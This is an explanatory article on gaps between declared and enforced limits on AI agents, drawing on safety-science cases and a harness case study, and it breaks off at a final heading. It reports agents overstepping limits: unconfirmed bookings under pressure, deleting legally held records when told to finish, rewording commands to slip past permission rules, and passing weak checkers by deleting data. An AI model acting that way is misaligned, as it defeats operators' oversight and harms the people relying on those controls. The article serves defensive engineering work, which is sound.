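# Gaps between documented AI safety controls and controls actually enforced in operation

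## What a declared limit is and what makes it hold

A *declared limit* is a restriction on an AI system that the organisation building or using it has stated in a policy, contract, configuration file or instruction. It might cap spending or running time, forbid certain tools, require a person's approval, filter dangerous answers or keep the system off the internet. To hold, a declared limit needs an *enforcement point*, a place in the software or in a working procedure where something checks an action against the limit and can stop it. When the running system stops less than the declared limit covers, the difference is an *enforcement gap*.

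In an invented case, an online shop has an AI system tidy its files and records overnight under three rules. The system may spend up to 50 dollars a day. It has no access to the production database, the live one that holds customers' orders. A person must approve every deletion.

### Agents, tools and harnesses

The shop's system is an *agent*: an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. A *tool* is one specific action, such as reading a file or running a command. The model itself only turns text into text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, explains that a model can express the intent to use a tool but can't carry it out. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs its steps, gives it tools and applies limits. Some engineers use the word only for the part that runs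 the steps and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while others use it for everything except the model.

At each step the model writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and its inputs. The harness reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the line between the model's decision and the resulting action the execution boundary, and describes it as the only place where enforcement is possible. That is slightly too strong, since a harness can also leave a tool off the list it offers the model, but the boundary is the right place to look for enforcement.

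The check at that boundary may be a fixed rule or a *classifier*, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks prohibited ones. The AI company Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions.

### From the sentence to the stop

Each model reply costs the shop money, so the natural place to check the 50-dollar limit is the loop that requests replies. The harness adds up the cost and stops making calls once the total reaches 50 dollars. This works if somebody has entered the limit in a setting, the harness has the right prices, and the agent has no other way to spend money.

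The database rule could stay a sentence in the agent's instructions, but then it holds only if the model complies. The shop could instead leave database tools out of the harness. However, if the agent can run shell commands (typed commands to the operating system), it can still connect with a short script, provided a password is stored somewhere on the machine. Or the database administrator could give the agent no account. The database would then reject the connection whatever the model writes, unless the agent finds somebody else's password.

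Limits on deletions are the most complicated to enforce. The harness has to recognise a deletion, hold it, show it to a person and wait for their decision. Nothing else may delete in the meantime, and the person has to read what is on the screen.

### Where a limit can sit

A limit that exists only in a policy document depends entirely on people. Some employee must read it and turn it into a setting or a habit, and the habit must survive a busy week. (Safety researchers separate work-as-imagined, the work as rules suppose it, from work-as-done, and call the slow movement of practice away from a rule drift.)

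Many limits are written as instructions to the model. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the instruction files of 64 popular software projects into 2,116 statements. They classed 64% as policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. Of those policies, 83% concerned things a computer could observe, such as file contents, commands or the order of events. These are probably left to the model partly because only 26.4% of them named everything a check would need. For example, an operating system cannot enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until somebody specifies which command runs the tests.

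An instruction holds only if the model complies, and models mostly do until something pushes them not to. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested an airline-booking agent whose written policy required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change. With cooperative simulated customers, the agent never broke the rule. With customers who at first answered "just do it and stop asking", it made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks with one model and in 29 of 128 runs with another. Sikaroudi then moved the rule into the harness, which withheld the booking tools until the customer's latest message contained a yes. Violations fell to zero, as expected, because the gate and the measurement used the same test for a yes. The more useful results are that the prompt-only version failed and that task success did not differ significantly between the two versions.

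Pressure can also come from the operator. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a documented rule, such as shrinking a record store so far that they had to delete records under a legal hold. The agents could always stop and report the problem. Across four models, they broke the rule in 29.2% of runs, and in 58.3% when the researchers added a line telling them to see the task through and repeated it whenever they tried to stop. These percentages do not carry over to ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to be impossible within the rules. The doubling is still worrying, since operators add that sort of line to get more work done.

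A limit enforced by the harness does not depend on the model choosing to comply. Anthropic states that in Claude Code the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that written instructions affect what the model tries but not what the program allows. The operator writes rules that deny an action, ask the user about it or allow it, and the program applies them in that order. The limit still depends on the operator's configuration, the harness code and the form of the action. For example, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` (which sends code to a shared repository) does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and is not a security boundary. Zheng and colleagues point to a related gap, in which a check on tool requests misses a forbidden command inside a script that the agent wrote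 earlier and now runs.

The operating system, the tool and the database sit below the harness. A sandbox, which confines a program's access to files and the network, holds however a command is worded, but only for programs inside it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for the university's own users, warns that Claude Code reaches files in two ways. Shell commands run inside the built-in sandbox, but the built-in tool for reading files runs outside it and needs its own permission rule. At the database, the administrator has to give each account the correct rights, and after that the limit holds whatever the model or harness does.

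*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends checks at several levels rather than placing every limit as close to the resource as possible. A check close to the model has plenty of information about the task but little power to stop anything. The service that controls the resource has more power, but it often receives only the name on the credential. The shop's database, for example, can reject an account but cannot determine on its own whether a person approved a particular deletion. Surapani and colleagues do not consider a prompt an enforcement point, though they grant that training models to respect rules reduces the number of bad requests the real checks must catch.

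The last place is the provider's servers, where the company that runs the model processes each request. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a hard limit after which requests fail, whether or not the agent cooperates. The customer must switch the hard limit on, and the provider's metering must keep up; OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed the amount. A bigger problem for the shop is that the limit is monthly. Fifty dollars a day becomes 1,500 dollars for a 30-day month, and the agent could spend all of it on the first night.

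### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of relevant actions that pass through the enforcement point:

coverage = relevant actions that pass through the enforcement point ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose the shop's agent tries to delete 40 files in one night. It sends 30 of the deletions through the delete tool, where the harness holds each one for approval, and performs the other 10 inside a cleanup script. Coverage is 30/40, or 75%. The employee on duty approves 27 requests and rejects 3. The approval log looks complete because it contains 30 requests and 30 decisions, but it doesn't include the 10 deletions in the script. Nobody can calculate coverage from the enforcement point's own records, so the total has to come from another source, such as the file system. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its advice on testing agents, between an agent's statement that it has booked a flight and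 the existence of a reservation in the database.

Suppose an agent has a 50-dollar spending cap, but the harness counts only the agent's own model calls and not those of helper agents that the agent starts on a separate account. If the counted calls make up 60% of total spending, the cap stops the agent when real spending reaches 50/0.6, or about 83 dollars. In general, a cap *L* stops the agent at *L/c*, where the coverage *c* is the fraction of spending counted and stays constant. At zero coverage, the cap never stops the agent.

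A high coverage figure can mislead because the formula counts every deletion equally, and the one that goes unchecked may be the deletion of the customer archive. Coverage also measures only the share of actions checked, not how well they are checked. Security engineers have long aimed for 100% coverage under the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected object to pass through the authorisation that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces this principle to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act.

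### Four conditions of a limit

A limit is enforced when every relevant action passes through a check that blocks violations rather than only reporting them. An enforced spending limit is usually called a *hard cap*. It still counts as one if spending exceeds it by a few cents before the meter updates.

Many limits are enforced on only part of the activity, even some that are carefully documented. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that blocks new usage, but only for one service in one project. Requests already under way run to completion, and fixed charges for storage and computing continue. Approval steps can also be partial, though less visibly. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined six widely used agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses. Five offered approval before an action, and in all five the pause held up one branch of the work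 while a parallel action in the same step went ahead. A person could click "reject" after the parallel action had taken effect. The danger arises only when models issue such parallel actions. In Khan's more natural customer-service tests, models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear.

Some limits only raise an alert. The alerts-only budgets described in Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* send emails at chosen thresholds, but they don't stop anything unless the customer builds automation to do so. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, in which a system observes and evaluates an action, from enforcement, in which the system blocks or changes it. An alert provides mediation without enforcement. If the shop's agent reaches 50 dollars at 3 a.m. and keeps spending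 10 dollars an hour, it will have spent 110 dollars by the time the owner opens the email at 9 a.m.

Some declared limits are never checked. In version 0.0.3 of Sikaroudi's Concordat library, a developer could set a dollar budget, but the software that ran the agent took no action when the budget ran out; version 0.0.4 fixed this. A rule that exists only in a prompt is also unchecked, since nothing outside the model compares the agent's actions with it. Such a limit can appear to work for a long time because the model usually complies, and ordinary testing may not expose the exceptions. In Sikaroudi's first pressure run with one model, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent had not obtained the customer's consent, because the bookings ended up as expected.

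### Bad limits and defeated controls

Not every bad outcome under a written limit is an enforcement gap. If the shop's policy allows 5,000 dollars a day and the harness stops the agent at exactly 5,000, the shop may still go broke even though its controls worked. It needs a lower limit. The distinction is less clear when a written rule is translated into code. Sikaroudi's gate accepts any message containing "yes", and Sikaroudi concedes that "yes, but not that one" would pass. This is an enforcement gap because the airline's policy rightly requires consent to the change, but the code checks only for a word.

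A model that defeats a working control is also a separate problem. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish circumventing a control from not having one. An agent that finds an unknown flaw in a sandbox and breaks out through it has defeated a working control, so the sandbox needs repair and the model's behaviour needs to be examined closely. An agent that types `git -C . push` has usually defeated nothing, because the rule never covered that command, and the remedy is a wider rule or a check at a lower level. Some cases involve both problems. An agent that meets a refusal and then looks for an unguarded path is evading the limit, but it can succeed only because somebody left that path open.

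## How safety researchers explain departures from written rules

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk, and several other researchers asked why competent people in ordinary organisations stop following their rules. When an accident follows a broken rule, investigators usually blame the person who broke it. Rasmussen noted in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. He gave that figure little weight because, he argued, people depart from written instructions constantly, so after any accident it is easy to find somebody who did. Most of these researchers' evidence comes from accidents, which is the main weakness of the field.

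### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that two rubber rings, called O-rings, should have sealed. The presidential commission and the press settled on the explanation that managers under schedule and budget pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers' objections.

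The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years on the documents and rejected that story, as she explains in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that nobody broke a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. Her explanation is the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group repeatedly redefines signals of danger as acceptable. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders regard as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation.

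In her reconstruction, NASA repeatedly went through the same cycle. Engineers found a signal of danger, such as an O-ring that hot gas had eroded more than they expected. They officially acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk. Then the shuttle flew and came back. At the next sign of damage, reviewers compared it with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed for no erosion. Small allowances compound this way. If each review tolerated 20% more damage than the one before, six reviews would roughly triple the tolerated damage.

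Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that when something went wrong, the engineers would work out why and fix it. The repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning safely. But 24 safe flights are weaker evidence than they seem, because if every flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, 24 safe returns in a row would still happen about 62% of the time.

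On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. The weather was about 15 degrees colder than at any earlier shuttle launch, according to SmartBrief. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how this "no-go" softened into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness", which gave no temperature below which the launch should be stopped. The engineers lacked the data to prove that the cold was dangerous, and NASA's managers were used to asking for data. According to Vaughan, the managers who overruled them were following the organisation's norms.

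Vaughan's theory predicts that the dangerous standard will be in the official paperwork, as a series of proper approvals that each build on the last. An auditor who checks only whether people followed procedure will pass every approval, and an extra review will not help if it starts from the same baseline. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after NASA had come to accept foam striking the vehicle during launch, gives the theory some support. Vaughan had published seven years earlier, so this was closer to a test than most accident studies get, though she had not predicted that foam would be the problem.

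### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. Both flights belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The sky was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both flights.

Several written rules should have prevented this accident. Fighters had to sweep the zone before other allied aircraft entered. Aircraft entering the zone had to switch to the radio frequency and identification code used there. Fighter pilots who met an unknown aircraft had to report it to a command officer aboard the AWACS, who could stop an attack. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, traces what had happened to these rules by the morning of the accident.

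The helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they had an official exception to the sweep rule, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews also stayed on the frequency used outside the zone. Officers had described this to the operation's commander as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The written order required F-15 pilots to turn off anti-jamming mode when they spoke to several other types of aircraft without it, but it did not list Black Hawks, so the two flights could not have talked even on the same frequency.

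The lead F-15 pilot found the helicopters on radar, and electronic queries failed to identify them as friendly. He reported the contact twice. The AWACS crew knew Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell him. Each fighter then made one pass, at speeds and distances that made it unlikely the pilots would see the markings, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's auditors. The leader identified the helicopters as Iraqi Hinds and asked the other pilot to confirm. The other pilot replied "tally two". The leader took this as confirmation, but the other pilot later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters.

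Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour and a survivor of friendly fire himself, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Snook calls the underlying process *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, a psychology thesis, explains its four stages:

1. Planners write rules for the worst case. They assume that units will depend heavily on one another, and they add many safeguards.
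2. Units follow the rules on ordinary days, when much of what they are doing seems to serve no purpose.
3. Each unit adapts its routine to its own work. This is efficient and stable, and every day without an accident makes the new routine feel more correct.
4. A rare event makes the units depend on each other again. Each assumes that the others still follow the written rules, even though it has stopped doing so itself.

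After the accident, the organisation typically writes more rules. Bisbey argues that this widens the gap between procedure and practice and starts the cycle again.

Snook therefore expects trouble in the connections between units. An inspector who visited only the helicopter detachment would have found a routine that worked, and the same may have been true of the fighter squadron, but the two routines were dangerous in combination. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter crews complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them and asked for a way to communicate, but they didn't get new radios until afterward.

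GAO's interviews suggest a less forgiving explanation. Officials from the operation told the auditors that F-15 pilots had a discipline problem at the time. About a week before the shootdown, some of them had at first ignored an order to break off an interception, and the director of operations had responded by repeating the reporting rule aloud. Gradual forgetting would not explain a pilot breaking the rule a week after that reminder. But a representative of the Air Force's accident board told GAO that making this report "may not have been common practice", which fits Snook's explanation. Both explanations are probably partly right. Under either one, it made sense to later add Black Hawk flight times to the daily list of air missions, because fighter crews had lacked that information.

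### Rasmussen's boundary

Vaughan and Snook describe how practice moves, and Rasmussen's model explains why it tends to move in one direction. He pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

Rules and targets leave workers many choices, so they try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs, which moves practice away from bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to spend less effort, which moves it away from overload. Together, these pressures move practice towards the safety boundary. People notice quickly when a shortcut saves money or time, but they usually can't tell how much closer it has brought them to an accident.

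Backup safeguards make the boundary harder to see. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 operations, so both fail together once in 10,000. If the crew stops using one, the risk rises a hundredfold, but the next day's work looks the same. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences are likely to decay under cost pressure, because a single violation has no immediate noticeable effect.

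He illustrates this with the ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Operations managers transferred the ship to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. The crew changed its docking procedure. People in different departments were each trying to work cheaply and on time, and none of them could see how the others' decisions had affected the ship's safety margin.

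Three of Rasmussen's predictions go beyond the case studies. If engineers widen the safety margin, workers will probably use the extra room to work faster or more cheaply. Safety campaigns will help only while they continue, since the opposing pressure never stops. And if investigators remove the cause of one accident while the pressures remain, a different cause will probably set off the next. Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. He adds that no control system "will perform better than its measuring channel", so an organisation that measures only cost will not control anything else.

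The model has no units, however, so it gives the direction of movement but not the speed. A manager can't use it to estimate whether the boundary is a month or 20 years away.

### Dekker, Reason and the rule that moved

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on aviation safety, built on Rasmussen's model with the case of Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A nut had worn through on the jackscrew, the long screw that moves the horizontal part of the tail. Mechanics are supposed to grease this screw regularly. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, traces how the interval between greasings grew:

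| Year | Flight hours between greasings | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 | Manufacturer's original recommendation |
| 1985 | 700 | Greasing at every second "B check", a routine inspection every 350 hours |
| 1987 | 1,000 | B checks every 500 hours |
| 1991 | 1,200 | Greasing now at every eighth "A check", and A checks every 150 hours |
| 1994 | 1,600 | A checks every 200 hours |
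| 1996 | About 2,550 | Greasing every eight months, with no limit in flight hours |

Over the same period, the interval between checks for wear on the screw's thread grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, although the manufacturer had recommended 3,600. Nobody had to record the measurements over time, so the airline could not see a trend. At the last check, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit, and the rules were unclear about what to do. A later measurement showed less wear, and the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the parts.

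Dekker calls this *drift into failure*. It differs from Snook's case in an important way. Over Iraq, people stopped doing what the written rules required. At Alaska Airlines, the written interval itself changed, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. An inspector could therefore find that the maintenance schedule matched the current rule and still miss the problem. To find it, somebody would have had to compare the 1996 interval with the reasons for the 1960s one. (The airline may have missed its own relaxed schedule as well, since the recovered jackscrew showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous interval.)

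In very safe industries, Dekker expects major accidents to follow normal work, not a series of reported incidents. Mechanics at Alaska Airlines greased the screw at night from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through small panels that left little room to see. Nobody reported these conditions because they were a normal part of the job. If Dekker is right, somebody has to watch ordinary work to notice such conditions, as airlines do when they put observers on routine flights.

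The psychologist James Reason used the term *latent conditions* for weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators build into a system and that stay harmless until other events expose them. These weaknesses can exist without any drift. He contrasted them with *active failures*, the errors at the moment of the accident. *Sources of Failure* similarly distinguishes a triggering event, such as an operator's error, from deeper problems that often come from management or regulation. In Reason's well-known Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

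The Air Force's recognition training contained a good example. F-15 pilots had studied photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground, but none showed the extra fuel tanks that the helicopters carried in Iraq, which made them look more like Hinds. This training could be dangerous without any routine decaying. Reason's account thus predicts that a new organisation whose staff follow every rule can already have serious holes in its defences. Dekker fairly objects that such models are static, because they identify the holes without explaining how they form, but a list of holes is still useful to the people who have to close them.

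### The case for adapting the rules

Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel treats departures from written rules as a normal part of getting work done, and he distinguishes work-as-imagined from work-as-done to make this point. In Hollnagel (2014), designers, planners and auditors at an organisation's "blunt end" imagine the work, and people at its "sharp end" do it. Planners have to imagine other people's work, but they can be wrong about it. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, warns against assuming that the imagined version is correct and treating every difference as a deviation.

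Hollnagel predicts that people depart from written rules even when nothing goes wrong, since they adjust their work in much the same way whether the result is a success or an accident. If he is right, finding that workers departed from a procedure before an accident explains little, because they probably also departed from it on hundreds of uneventful days.

There is a strong argument that organisations need at least some of these departures. A rule's author usually considers one task at a time, while the worker has several under way and faces conditions that the author never saw. Rasmussen writes that rules are, in practice, "never followed to the letter". His best evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which civil servants delay their office's work by obeying its rules. Even in nuclear power stations, where work is about as tightly controlled as anywhere, researchers have repeatedly found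 operators modifying their instructions. These violations looked quite rational given the workload and the time available.

Adaptation can also make work safer. Resilience engineers study how systems cope with surprises. In their view, summarised in Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), no design is ever complete and operators have to fill the gaps. Their adjustments usually help and occasionally contribute to an incident, but investigators tend to notice only the harmful ones. On this view, an organisation that punishes every departure may lose the improvisation that has been keeping it safe. Provan, Woods and colleagues, in *Safety II professionals*, call the alternative to centralised control "guided adaptability".

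This argument shows that some departures are necessary, but not that any particular one is safe. The helicopter crews had a sensible reason to stay on the outside frequency, and their commander knew about it, but nobody changed the fighter pilots' instructions to match. The Alaska mechanic's head lamp was different because nobody else's safety depended on the mechanic working without one. The safety of a departure probably depends most on whether other people are relying on the old rule, and whether somebody has told them that it no longer holds.

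### Objections to drift stories

Anyone who works backwards from a crash can find a path that leads to it. Investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown identified more than 130 mistakes, which can be arranged to support many different explanations. Leveson and colleagues observe that Snook, GAO and the mother of one of the dead officers gave significantly different explanations of the accident. The evidence was also poor at crucial points. The fighter pilots testified while under investigation for negligent homicide, and their leader had forgotten to turn on his cockpit recording. Nobody has fully explained why the electronic identification failed, so an equipment fault unrelated to drift may have contributed.

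Hindsight affects drift researchers as much as the investigators they criticise. Dekker points out that holes in the defences are easy to find after a crash. Gradual movement towards the crash is just as easy to find afterwards. In 1991, moving from 1,000 hours to 1,200 would have looked like one of many schedule changes, most of which never hurt anybody.

Drift theories are also hard to falsify. Engineering Ideas' *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a set of notes on Dekker's later book, describes drift as an inevitable by-product of normally functioning processes. If every organisation drifts, drift can't explain why one airline had a crash and another did not. Bisbey, who is sympathetic to the theory, wrote in 2014 that researchers had gathered all their information on practical drift after accidents. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to record how far practice had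 moved in many organisations and then see which of them had accidents. This would take a long time in industries where accidents are rare.

Defenders of the theory can reply, in part, that Vaughan and Dekker relied heavily on documents written before the accidents. Hindsight can't have produced the dates and numbers in them, such as the more than eightfold increase in the greasing interval, though it can influence which ones a researcher selects. The documents are good evidence that standards move in small approved steps, but much weaker evidence that such movement usually ends in disaster.

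Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, has a different complaint, about Hollnagel's proposed remedy. Hollnagel distinguishes *Safety-I*, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, from *Safety-II*, which aims for as many as possible to go right. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson replies that Safety-I as he describes it bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Hospitals, for example, introduce infection control without waiting for an outbreak.

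Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, also criticizes the definitions. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota, which is something going right, while leaking toxic chemicals, which is something going wrong. Production and leaks can increase together, so counting successes reveals little about safety. Leveson thinks studying success can be dangerous, because a long run without losses makes people overconfident. NASA's history with the O-rings is an example.

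Leveson's alternative is to identify the hazards and design them out. If tubes for oxygen, medication and nutrition have incompatible connectors, a tired nurse can't join the wrong pair. A policy of checking the tubes will reduce the mistakes but probably won't eliminate them. Leveson accepts that people vary their work for good reasons, and she wants systems in which this variation isn't hazardous. According to Surfing Complexity, she regards reliance on human adaptation as a danger, while resilience engineers regard it as unavoidable.

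Hollnagel and his supporters have good answers to some of these criticisms. Flight Safety Foundation reports that he credits Safety-I with large reductions in risk and presents Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. *From Safety I to Safety II* (2022), a white paper, recommends keeping most existing methods and staying alert to possible failure, so it does not advise people to learn only from success. Safety-II also involves studying how people did the work as well as the outcome. At Alaska Airlines, an observer who went up in the lift truck at night would have learned a lot about the jackscrew that counting safe landings could not reveal.

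Leveson's approach is clearly better where engineers know the hazard and can afford to remove it. The connectors are a good example, although she concedes that universal ones are cheaper. The resilience engineers have the stronger case where nobody foresaw the hazard, since designers can't remove a hazard that nobody has identified. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments in this debate and two related ones have remained remarkably stable over the years. Hollnagel also leaves the complaint about definitions mostly unanswered. Unless somebody specifies what "going right" means in a particular workplace, two observers can watch the same shift and disagree about whether it was safe.

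## A time limit declared in 69 agent programs and checked only between attempts

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe an enforcement gap in their own open-source harness. After proving mathematically that every run would stop within its declared bounds, they discovered that the harness checked one of those bounds, the time limit, only between attempts. In Reason's terms this was a latent condition, and it would have done damage if the workload had not been a demonstration.

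The harness comes with 69 small programs, each of which gives an agent one task, such as making a financial ledger balance. After each attempt, a checker, which is separate code that the agent is not allowed to edit, examines the files. If the checker rejects them, the agent tries again, up to a declared number of attempts. The harness ignores the agent's own statement that it has finished. Each program also declares a time limit, which doubles as a rough spending cap because longer runs usually cost more.

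### One comparison with the clock

The harness validated the time limit when it loaded a program, replaced a blank with a default of one hour, displayed the limit before the run and recorded it in the log. But it compared the elapsed time with the limit only at the start of each attempt, not while the attempt was running.

Because the time limit was checked only between attempts, a program with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds. The attempt stopped only because the runner, the part of the harness that launches the agent, had its own default limit of 300 seconds, which the program had not declared.

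The time limit was partly enforced, since the check prevented new attempts from starting late. But an attempt that began at 119 seconds could still run for another 300, so the real limit was about 420 seconds. The overrun can be as long as one attempt, which hardly matters if attempts take less than a second. In the tests, a demonstration worker stood in for a real agent and finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds, so even ten attempts took only 4 seconds, far below the limit.

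After the repair, the harness calculates the remaining time immediately before each attempt, and the runner stops the agent when that time runs out. This is an ordinary engineering technique; Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, has long let operators set a deadline that ends a job whatever its code is doing.

The repaired limit still doesn't cover the checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues exempted it because a check that stops halfway gives no verdict. In the version they released, the checker may take as long as the time limit itself, so a run can last up to twice its declared time. They disclose this, but an operator who reads only the limit would not know it.

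### Sixty seconds for ten attempts

Repairing the first defect exposed a second. Of the 69 programs, 65 declared a limit of 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or 6 seconds per attempt. To see how much time real agents need, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran agents from four providers twice on four of the programs and timed 31 completed turns (a turn is the agent's part of an attempt).

| Basis | Seconds per attempt | Seconds for ten attempts |
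|---|---|---|
| Demonstration worker | 0.4 | 4 |
| Original limit | 6 | 60 |
| Median real turn | 48.3 | 483 |
| 75th percentile of real turns | 72.5 | 725 |
| New allowance | 90 | 900, plus a reserve |
| Slowest real turn | 270.6 | 2,706 |

The paper's own measurements don't support its claims that no program's limit was long enough for even one real turn and that strict enforcement would have halted every run during its first attempt. The median turn fits within 60 seconds, and in the published table of 16 runs with real agents, 10 finished in less than a minute. The limit was still much too short, since it would have stopped the other 6 runs and left almost no time for a second attempt.

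More importantly, the lack of enforcement hid the fact that the limit was set to the wrong value. If the harness had cut off 6 of the 16 runs, somebody would have asked why. But the harness checked the limit only between attempts, and all 16 agents succeeded on their first attempt, so the limit never stopped a run and its owner got no evidence about whether the value made sense.

This creates an awkward problem for anybody who repairs an enforcement gap. On the day the limit starts to work, programs that used to succeed may fail, and the obvious response is to turn it off again. It is probably better to measure normal use first and correct the value before enforcing it. Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered the wrong values only after they had started to enforce the limit, and they then derived new ones from the measured turns. Their new formula is:

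time limit = attempts × 90 seconds + reserve

For ten attempts this gives 900 seconds (15 minutes) plus the reserve. The reserve is time for a final turn in which the agent writes down what it has done, so that the next run doesn't have to start over. If the reserve were 60 seconds, the program would declare 960 seconds, and the agent would have to stop its main work at 900. The declared total includes the reserve because otherwise the final turn would run past the declared limit.

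The 90 seconds is the 75th percentile of the measured turns, rounded up generously. The authors had two reasons for not using the slowest turn. First, allowing ten attempts at that speed would set a limit of 2,706 seconds, which would almost never take effect, because ten attempts at the 75th percentile take only 725 seconds and the cap on attempts would end the run first. Second, the slowest turn was unstable, rising from 177.6 seconds in the first set of runs to 270.6 in the second, while the 75th percentile was 72.5 both times. Two small sets of runs are weak evidence that the 75th percentile is stable, but the first reason is enough on its own.

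### Copies that no longer matched

Two other controls had failed because programmers had copied code instead of sharing it. The harness was supposed to stop a run after several consecutive attempts that changed nothing. Six runners each had their own copy of the code that detected changes, and every copy compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the run. Once any attempt had changed a file, every later attempt also seemed to have changed something, so the harness couldn't detect a stuck agent. A working version saves up to seven attempts out of ten, or nearly six minutes at the median turn length.

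The other case involved the list of forbidden actions. Seven runners each had their own copy of the code that assembles the agent's instructions. The copies had diverged into four versions, two of which omitted the list. Unless a program supplied its own instructions, an agent using either version was not told what it must not modify. The harness still rejected results that broke the rules, so the agent could waste an attempt breaking a rule it had never been given. The rules were enforced but not declared, which is the reverse of the usual gap.

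Some of the copies had comments stating that they matched an original, but no test compared them. The authors replaced each set with a single shared version.

### Checkers that passed bad work

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the checkers. They took files that a checker had accepted, damaged them and ran the checker again. This exposed 47 faults in programs that had already passed review:

- In 20 cases a checker accepted damaged work.
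- In 14 it still accepted damaged work after a partial repair.
- In 11 it reported that it could not run, when it should have rejected the work.
- In 2 it rejected acceptable work.

The paper's abstract gives the impression that all 47 let bad work through, but the last two groups did not.

The faulty checkers typically passed when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. The ledger checker, for example, required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the checker did not test whether any had been deleted. The repaired checker looks for each original transaction.

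A checker for invented legal citations had a subtler version of this fault. It searched for citations using a pattern built from a list of known law reports, then compared each citation it found with the same list. The search missed any citation to a series that wasn't on the list, so an invented case citing such a series passed. Invented cases are probably more likely than real ones to cite an unlisted series.

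The authors found the same weakness in 14 of the harness's own tests, which could pass when there was nothing to examine. Three of these were security tests, including one that checked that no tool accepted a file path. All three still passed after the authors removed every tool.

In a later audit, two commercial AI agents found three checks with a different flaw: they relied on information from the thing being checked. The harness required every passing verdict to include a reason, but it relied on the verdict object to report whether the reason was empty, and the object could report this falsely. A log entry identified the checker that made a decision by a name that the checker itself supplied. An installation test used a stand-in for the real system, and the stand-in accepted a command that many real systems reject. Testing whether something is present would not catch these flaws, because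 nothing is missing. The harness has to get its information from a source that the thing being checked doesn't control.

### From zero to 23.3%

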